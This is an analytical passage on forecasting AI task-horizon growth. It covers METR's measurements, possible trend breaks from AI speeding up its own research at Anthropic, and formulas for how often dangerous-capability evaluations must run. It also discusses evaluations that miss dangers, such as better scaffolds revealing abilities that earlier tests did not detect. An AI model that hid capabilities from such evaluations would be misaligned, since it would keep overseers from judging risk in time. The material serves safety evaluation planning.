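The change of task suite complicates the comparison further. METR calculated the bound on its original suite but measured the later models on TH1.1, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the bound by the same percentages would put it at 15 to 21 hours, even further above OpenAI's models. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" is above the lower figure but could be above or below the higher one.

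One successful bound is weak evidence for the method, since a correct 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40, and even a badly calibrated one would usually hold. METR acknowledged in the report that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. Publishing the median as well would help later checks reveal a bias much sooner, because it would show up as a few results consistently above or below the median.

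### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Kwa and colleagues' main forecast from 2025 now looks much too slow. They predicted that the first model with a one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2029. Their 80% interval began in mid-2028 and ended in either mid-2030 or mid-2031, as the paper gives both dates. If the horizon continues to double every 3.6 months from its November 2026 level, a model will reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027, more than a year before the interval begins.

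To get that interval, the researchers randomly changed their data 10,000 times for each source of error, such as the choice of tasks or the noise in the human times, and recalculated the date each time. But every recalculation assumed that the past growth rate would continue. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, which the interval did not include. They also included an alternative forecast based on growth in 2024 and 2025, which gave a 50% chance that the date would fall in 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven models, but it has turned out to be more accurate.

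The faster rate also predicted well when models would reach a horizon of one work week, or 40 hours. The paper gave o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes. Starting from o3, the paper's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days puts the 40-hour horizon in October 2027. One doubling every 4 months puts it in October 2026, the month after GPT-6 Astra came out.

For most of 2025, nobody could tell whether a seven-month or a four-month doubling time was right. METR noted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell between the two trends' predictions and was compatible with both. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, the slower trend gives 2 hours 17 minutes nine months later, and the faster one gives 4 hours 26 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, was much closer to the slower trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same week, was slightly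 above the faster one. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the growth rate for the following year.

Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a trend line on which each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the one before. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader took the line to predict an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was about 25 minutes, and the reader could not see how any model that year would be eight times better. No model was, and Claude Opus 4.5 ended the year with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, more than three doublings short of the predicted 4 hours.

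METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 gave an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The forecast was therefore only a few months early, although it was off by a factor of nine at the end of 2025. The error in months is more useful for scheduling, because evaluators need to know how much warning a forecast would have given. An evaluator who had dismissed the forecast in December would have had very little warning.

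In late 2025, METR staff answered an informal poll about the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These answers imply a median of about 22 hours. Respondents also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable figure to report, because it had so few long tasks. November's work-week result is already well above the implied median, although METR had to build a new suite to obtain it.

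The growth rate implied by the poll was reasonable. The best horizon METR had published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, and reaching 22 hours by the end of 2026 required a doubling about every 4.4 months. Starting instead from Claude Opus 4.5's later TH1.1 figure of 5 hours 20 minutes, the same rate gives about 43 hours. If the staff were reasoning from the published figure, most of their error came from an outdated starting horizon.

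Ajeya Cotra of METR made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She started from the right level, about 5 hours, but used a growth rate that was too slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that she had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and raised the result slightly. She also gives the results of other choices:

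| Period used for the growth rate | Doubling time | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 3.9 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The November figure of about 40 hours had already reached Cotra's 80th percentile with more than a month of the year left. She had also dated the 5-hour horizon to the beginning of January, although Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, so her projection left out another month of growth.

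She concludes that she would have done better to forecast from the previous year's growth. That rule would have worked in 2026 but failed badly in 2024. Extending the slow growth between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o gives a horizon of about 6 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every seven months gives 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon was 60 minutes. An evaluator would be safer calculating both the long-run and the recent rate and planning by the shorter doubling time, although in 2024 even that would have predicted much too little growth.

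Cotra revised her forecast after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally and looked at the model's results on the hardest tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts and four every time. She now guessed that the longest time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026.

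The revised forecast may be too high. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the trend continues from its release in September, the best horizon at the end of December will be about 85 hours. That is less than a month of growth short of 100 hours, so the revised forecast is still likely to be better than the original.

Forecasts of the pace of progress have also tended to be too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. There was no clear slowdown by November, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models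 were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify the estimate. If it is right and the acceleration continues, projections that assume a constant doubling time will again give crossing dates that are too late.

The poll and Cotra's first forecast were about 0.8 doublings too low by November, or roughly three months of growth. An evaluator projecting a year ahead should therefore be prepared for a crossing three months before the central date. Three months is a minimum allowance because it is based on only two forecasts, both made by people at the same organisation using the same data.

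All these checks concern benchmark tasks. Forecasts of what agents can do in real research have more often been too high, as Naam argues from the slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work. An evaluator who adds a three-month safety margin to a benchmark forecast should not apply the same correction to a forecast of real research, because past errors there have tended to be in the opposite direction.

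## Allowing for a break in the trend

METR calculates its confidence intervals by assuming that the process behind past growth will continue. If that process changes, the actual outcome can fall far outside even a correctly calculated interval, as seems likely with Kwa and colleagues' interval for the date of the first one-month horizon.

### How the growth rate could change

AI could speed up its own development. An evaluator would then see each doubling take less time than the last.

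An algorithmic advance, such as a better training method, is more likely to cause a jump. The horizon might rise by an extra doubling in a single release and then go back to growing at the old rate. Compute can move the horizon above or below the trend, since a large new data centre allows a stronger model than the trend implies, and a shortage of chips or power leads to a weaker one.

The effect of a pause depends on what developers stop. If all leading developers stop training for three months, the crossing comes three months later. If they only hold back releases, their internal models keep improving, and the lead over released models grows by a month every month. An evaluator who tracks only released models would think progress had stopped. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic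 using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The best evidence of a break comes from inside Anthropic, where METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026 whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, though Anthropic refused a small number of data requests. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement, under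 which Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October.

METR estimates that growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

The result depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and the low end would be hardly any break. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A forecast for the whole industry should give the 1.4 more weight, because the record-setting models on METR's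 chart come from several developers.

METR's overall judgement, based on the index and other evidence, is a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. Team members still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

Unreleased models made a large difference to the estimate. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Rodriguez adds that all three are better than any model the public has seen. Model 2 had therefore been ahead of every public model for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. In its projection for OpenAI a year earlier, METR had allowed for a lead of only 60 days.

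The internal models also help to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. Zvi says that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out. The distinction matters for a forecast because a company's lead over the old trend stays fixed after a single jump but grows every month if its pace has increased.

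### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it lasted.

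Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

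The amount of code merged is harder to exaggerate, but it is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, even though coding is only part of research. But the code may well be less concise, since agents can easily write longer code than people would. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

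Even a true twelvefold gain in output would speed up progress less than twelvefold. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, as in the earlier illustration, the pace would be 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimated their gains or extra output helps less than the square root implies.

METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, because METR underrated causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, because further automation would add to the speed-up, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

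Outsiders cannot settle which errors are larger because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so add to the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but evaluators elsewhere cannot recalculate the twofold figure, so they should treat it as expert testimony.

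### What a similar speed-up would do to the horizon forecast

As a rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the Epoch index, which gives a rough way to convert AECI growth into horizon growth. If a similar rule holds for AECI and the 50% horizon, that horizon doubles 1.9 times as often when AECI grows 1.9 times as fast.

The table applies this to the November forecast from the previous section, which starts with GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in early September 2026 and ends at 167 hours.

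| Speed-up | Doubling time | Crossing of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | mid-April 2027 |
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's overall range) | 2.8 months | late February 2027 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 2.6 months | mid-February 2027 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's models) | 1.9 months | around 1 January 2027 |
| 3 times (high end of METR's overall range) | 1.2 months | mid-November 2026 |

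With a threefold speed-up, some developer would have crossed the threshold before METR published GPT-6 Astra's horizon. The dates are too early if the 3.6 months already include part of the speed-up.

Released models' horizons do not show a change of this size so far. METR's November doubling time of about 110 days is almost the same as its January figure of 109 days for models released since 2024. This is only mild evidence against a break, because the two figures come from different task suites and a trend line fitted partly to older models would hide much of a change that began in October 2025. Horizons from early 2026 do not help settle this, because METR's suite was nearly saturated by then.

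### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

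METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

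Anthropic's position changed in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, it determined that the company itself had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the research is heading.

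If progress is twice as fast as before and the guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase is right, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before, which is well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. A measurement this imprecise could not have shown which day Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic was right to decide from a forecast, though a company that does so must accept that it may declare the threshold met some months early.

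### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The pace of progress can double without continuing to accelerate. If AI gives researchers a fixed amount of help, progress speeds up once and then stays at the higher rate. It keeps accelerating only if each generation of models adds enough help to make up for research getting harder.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this balance as a number r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. A simple model shows why. Let R be all the research effort so far and A the efficiency of AI software, with A = Rʳ. Once AI systems do all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes

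q = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past AI progress by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Each doubling would take 89% as long as the last if r were 1.2, and 72% as long if it were 1.9. If r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

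Several things could keep AI progress from accelerating. New ideas need experiments, and the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if those experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, though nobody yet knows whether they do. Training runs can take three months or more, and adding AI researchers does not directly shorten them. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, although models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Some research tasks may also resist automation for a long time.

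Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Growing inputs can explain rapid progress even if AI isn't speeding up its own development, since a company can offset diminishing returns by continuing to add compute and staff. METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because it would require a remarkable increase in some input besides compute. It now thinks the work done by AI has provided that increase.

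The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts depends on how much room reinforcement learning has left to grow. A developer can increase the compute for reinforcement learning by buying more compute or by giving it a larger share of the total. If the total triples every year and the share rises from 1% to 10% in a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. If the share is already 50%, raising it to 100% allows only sixfold growth that year, and only threefold growth the year after.

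The arithmetic is sound, but the prediction holds only if AI progress depends mainly on the amount of this compute. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. The predicted slowdown could still occur by the end of 2027.

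### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Suppose the next doubling takes d months and every later one takes q times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

T = d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

With d = 3.6 months and q = 0.9, the first four doublings take 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.6 months. The table compares the waits, in months, under steady acceleration, a constant doubling time, and a sudden jump of one doubling followed by growth at the old rate.

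| Doublings left | Constant doubling time | Each takes 90% as long | Each takes 72% as long | Jump of one doubling now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 3.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 11.9 | 25.2 |

If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, a threshold 2.1 doublings away arrives less than two weeks early, but one 8 doublings away arrives more than eight months early. Steady acceleration therefore matters much more to a long-range forecast than to the date of the next test. A jump brings every threshold forward by the same 3.6 months, which is about half the wait when 2.1 doublings are left and an eighth of it when 8 are left. An evaluator close to the threshold should worry more about a jump than about steady acceleration.

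The 90% and 72% columns correspond roughly to the low and high ends of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. However, those estimates apply to software efficiency after AI has automated all the research, and time horizons may not follow the same path. The 72% column is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

The formula also breaks down if an evaluator extends it far enough. As n grows, T approaches d / (1 − q), which is 36 months at q = 0.9. Under the formula, AI would reach every horizon, however long, within three years, so the acceleration must stop before then.

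Steady acceleration is hard to detect early. After three doublings at q = 0.9, almost ten months have passed and the doubling time has fallen by 27%, from 3.6 to 2.6 months. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 spans a factor of 1.5, so a change of that size could easily fall within it. An evaluator who waits for proof from the horizons alone will have waited most of a year.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

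The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. Zvi quotes its November 2026 update, in which every forecaster expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, previously had a median of around 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

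The 2027 forecast holds only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters urged developers to slow down or pause. They said METR's report was the biggest influence on their update. They calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of their original scenario. Zvi, who also takes rapid progress in 2027 seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%.

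An evaluator who has already shortened the doubling time because of METR's findings should not shorten it again because of these forecasts, since that would count the same evidence twice. The milestones also require research judgement, which time horizons hardly measure, so their forecast dates cannot be used as the dates for crossing a threshold set in hours.

The acceleration surprised the forecasters. According to Zvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given something like it only about a 4% chance. A forecaster who writes down a small probability for a break in the trend can at least revise it when the evidence comes in.

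### Adding the chance of a break to the projection

A forecaster who feels uneasy about the trend may simply stretch the interval a little at both ends. A better method is to write down a few scenarios, give each a probability, and calculate the crossing date separately in each. If scenario i has probability wᵢ, and Fᵢ(t) is the chance of a crossing within t months in that scenario, the overall chance is

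P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t) + …

The example below uses the earlier case with 3.8 doublings left. The spread in each scenario comes from the formula for σ_T in the previous section, with an error of 0.93 doublings in the current horizon and an error of one eighth in the doubling time.

| Scenario | Probability | Doubling time | Expected wait | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing within 6 months |
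|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 60% | 3.6 months | 13.7 months | 3.8 months | 2% |
| Growth speeds up 1.9 times | 25% | 1.9 months | 7.2 months | 2.0 months | 27% |
| Growth slows to the long-run rate | 15% | 7 months | 26.6 months | 7.3 months | 0.2% |

The overall chance of a crossing within six months is 8%, four times as high as when the trend is certain to continue. More than four fifths of that 8% comes from the scenario in which growth speeds up.

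The probabilities are judgements with some basis in past data. METR's record since 2019 contains one clear acceleration, in 2024, and a possible second in October 2025. If such breaks come at random, one or two in about seven and a half years imply a 14% or 26% chance of another within 13.7 months. The record also contains one slow stretch, the 14 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the same calculation gives about a 14% chance of a slowdown. A base rate drawn from one or two events is very uncertain, so the evaluator should show how much the answer depends on it. If the evaluator lowers the probability of a speed-up from 25% to 10% and adds the difference to the probability that the trend continues, the chance of a crossing within six months is 4%. If the probability of a speed-up is 40% instead, the chance is 12%.

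| Date by which the chance of a crossing reaches | Trend certain to continue | With possible breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 13.7 months | 12.8 months |
| 90% | 18.6 months | 23.8 months |

Allowing for possible breaks makes the median date less than a month earlier and the 10% date two and a half months earlier. The evaluator could get the same 10% date by widening the interval, but would have to multiply its standard deviation by about 1.5, and the original interval gives no basis for choosing that number.

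The illustration assumes that both breaks begin immediately, which somewhat overstates the early danger, since a speed-up that starts in month 5 can hardly affect month 6. A jump is just as easy to include as a scenario with fewer doublings left. With one fewer doubling and the usual growth rate, the chance of a crossing within six months is 13%. A pause in training is a separate scenario, with the expected length of the pause added to the wait.

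Explicit probabilities also let the evaluator update the forecast when the next model is measured. Suppose the best horizon doubles twice in the next 3.6 months, and measured growth over such a period has a standard error of 0.7 doublings (an invented figure). The expected growth was one doubling under the continuing trend, 1.9 under the speed-up and about half a doubling under the slowdown. Bayes' rule multiplies each scenario's probability by how likely the result was under that scenario, then scales the three products to add up to 100%. The speed-up rises from 25% to 52%, the continuing trend falls from 60% to 45%, and the slowdown falls from 15% to 3%.

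## Calculating the interval between evaluations

A developer has to run an evaluation, judge the result and put safeguards in place before any of its models crosses the threshold. Nobody knows when that will happen, so the evaluator must choose an acceptable chance of being too late, then work backwards from the date when the chance reaches that level.

### The rule

Call a crossing unwarned if it happens before the developer has finished responding to the next evaluation. Let α be the accepted chance of an unwarned crossing, say 5%. From the crossing-date distribution, the evaluator reads off t_α, the number of months after the measured model's release by which the chance that a released model has crossed the threshold reaches α. With an internal lead L and a response time R, the longest permissible evaluation interval is

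I = t_α − L − R.

Subtracting L accounts for the developer having the model before the public does, and subtracting R leaves time to respond. The formula assumes that the last evaluation started on the measured model's release date. If it started a month later, the interval is a month shorter.

The median crossing date is the wrong choice for t_α, because there would then be a 50% chance of a crossing before the safeguards are ready. The median also hides how uncertain the forecast is. If crossing dates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval for a 5% chance is

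I = μ − 1.64σ − L − R,

so every extra month of standard deviation shortens the interval by 1.64 months. An evaluator who distrusts the forecast may be tempted to wait for better data before paying for another test. That would be a mistake, since a vague forecast leaves more room for an early crossing than a precise one with the same median.

α should be smaller the worse an unwarned crossing would be. In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. The protocol's illustrative limit on the risk of catastrophe was 1% over a developer's whole lifetime, which might leave less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. METR noted that this is far more risk than most industries tolerate. An α of 5% keeps the risk below 0.1% only if fewer than one in 50 unwarned crossings ends in catastrophe.

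The 5% risk also applies to each interval separately. If an evaluator waits the maximum time the rule permits for five intervals in a row, and the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one wait is too long. To keep the total risk at 5%, the evaluator can accept only about 1% per interval.

### The main example

In the February 2026 example, the best horizon is 12 hours, the threshold is 167 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which puts the central crossing date 13.7 months away. Subtracting an assumed internal lead of two months and a response time of three months leaves 8.7 months, so the next evaluation would have to start by late October 2026.

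If the true horizon was 66 hours, the top of METR's confidence interval, the crossing is 4.8 months away and the interval between evaluations is −0.2 months. A negative interval means that no schedule can give enough warning. The developer must already have safeguards in place, or delay the next model until they are.

The date when the chance of a crossing reaches 5% lies between these two cases. The standard deviation of the crossing date was 3.8 months, so the chance reaches 5% after about 7.5 months, leaving an interval of 2.5 months. If we include the earlier probabilities for a break in the trend, the chance reaches 5% after 5.3 months, and the interval shrinks to about a week. The table gives the longest interval, in months, for other choices of α.

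| Accepted chance of an unwarned crossing | Trend certain to continue | With possible breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 7.8 |

At 50%, the two columns differ by less than a month, so an evaluator could almost ignore the possibility of a break in the trend. At 5%, allowing for a break eliminates nearly the whole interval.

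An evaluator can also solve the formula for the measured horizon at which the interval reaches zero. If the trend is certain to continue and α is 5%, that horizon is about 20 hours, three doublings below the threshold. The internal lead and the response time account for 1.4 of those doublings, and the uncertainty in the forecast accounts for the rest. A developer could use this value as a trigger and have its safeguards ready by the time a released model's measured horizon reaches 20 hours.

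Developers rarely explain such a margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer at only 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because its framework mentions a "safety buffer" without describing the buffer or explaining what determines how often the tests run.

By November the best horizon was about 40 hours, twice the trigger. The median crossing date is 7.4 months after GPT-6 Astra's release in early September. Even by that estimate, the next evaluation has to start five months before the crossing, in mid-November. METR published the 40-hour result on 20 November, so an evaluator who relied on published horizons was already late.

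### How much models change between tests

The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(I/d) over an interval I, where d is the doubling time. The shortest doubling time in the table would apply if horizon growth everywhere sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic's models.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 months | 1.4 times | 3.0 times | 8.9 times | 80 times |
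| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

If evaluations are annual and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model could have a 17-hour horizon at one evaluation, and its successor could reach the 167-hour threshold by the next. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the successor would reach only about 55 hours.

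A yearly interval proved too long even for describing AI progress. The first International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, came out in January 2025, and by October its writers had decided to publish an update. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why, citing among other changes a threefold increase in the 50% horizon in seven months, from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

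### How long an evaluation takes

METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month. In that time, a task horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 21%.

A narrower test can be quicker but still depends on the developer. METR had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November 2025 and learned on 11 November which version was final. The next day it was told that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a first draft of the report on 14 November.

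Assessments of a whole company take longer. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60% in that time. Zvi notes that METR then had to submit its report of about 100 pages to Anthropic for redaction.

METR's study of four companies covered only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Featured Research* gives 19 May as the publication date, nine weeks later. The whole process took 13 weeks, enough for task horizons to grow by 80%.

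A developer can act before the public sees a report, so not all of the publication delay needs to count as response time. But it may also take time to settle what a result means. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research (METR, 2026). METR objected, for instance, that a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough. More than two months after the report, Anthropic and METR still disagreed about the strength of the evidence.

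The three-month response time in the example is therefore fairly optimistic. It might consist of one month to run the tests, one to judge the results, and one to switch on safeguards the developer has already built. If the developer first needs half a year to build better security for its model weights, the interval is negative.

If an interval is shorter than the time a test takes, evaluations have to overlap. In its protocol, METR considered testing after every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and accepted that several evaluations might then run at once unless the developer paused training. An advantage of scheduling tests by effective compute is that the next test comes sooner if the developer speeds up training. But the compute needed to double the horizon can change, so the evaluator still has to compare the compute schedule with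 the calendar.

Scheduling tests by calendar date works better for assessing a company than for assessing a single model, because a company usually has several models in development. METR (2025) announced plans for periodic assessments of each company as a whole. As of May 2026, the second round of stress tests was due to begin in a few months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). If it began in August, the rounds would be six months apart, and at 3.6 months per doubling the longest task horizon would roughly triple between them.

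### Evaluations that miss a danger

The interval formula assumes that an evaluation will reveal how close a model is to the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The tests may be too far apart, so that a model goes from an early warning sign to a dangerous ability between them. Or the dangerous ability may appear with no earlier sign, in which case more frequent tests would find it sooner but could not provide a warning.

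They also argue that a failed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% in a single attempt each and all of them in several attempts. If a better scaffold doubled the best model's horizon, the crossing would come 3.6 months earlier than forecast, more than the 2.5-month interval in the example.

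According to METR's protocol, if a developer's team spends a month trying to improve a model's performance and gains little, that is moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort to do better. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and later progress in scaffolds can make the same improvement easy. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way to keep AI safe, though evaluations can indicate the latest point at which somebody must act. The interval formula gives such a point, which comes sooner if the model has abilities that the evaluation missed.

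Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how late imperfect tests detect a danger. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and assume that the tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm. The estimated danger ŷ is the highest level at which any test finds something. If the model's true level is yₜ and the tests have a sensitivity r(u) at level u, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

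F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of having missed a crossing falls as e^(−km), where m is how far the true level has risen above the threshold. The estimate eventually averages 1/k levels below the true level, so quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average error to a quarter.

In their simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is usually 5, and the AI gains one level per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5.

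| Simulation | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | average delay 0.5 steps, almost no missed crossings | average delay 1.5 steps, just under 10% missed |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | average delay just under 0.5 steps, about 10% missed | average delay 1.27 steps, 40% missed |
| Same drop, with the danger threshold above it | average delay about 1 step, over 80% missed | average delay about 1 step, over 80% missed |

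The delays are averaged only over the crossings that the tests eventually detect, so the less sensitive tests in the second row seem to detect crossings faster, even though they miss four times as many. An evaluator who looked only at the delay would think the tests had improved.

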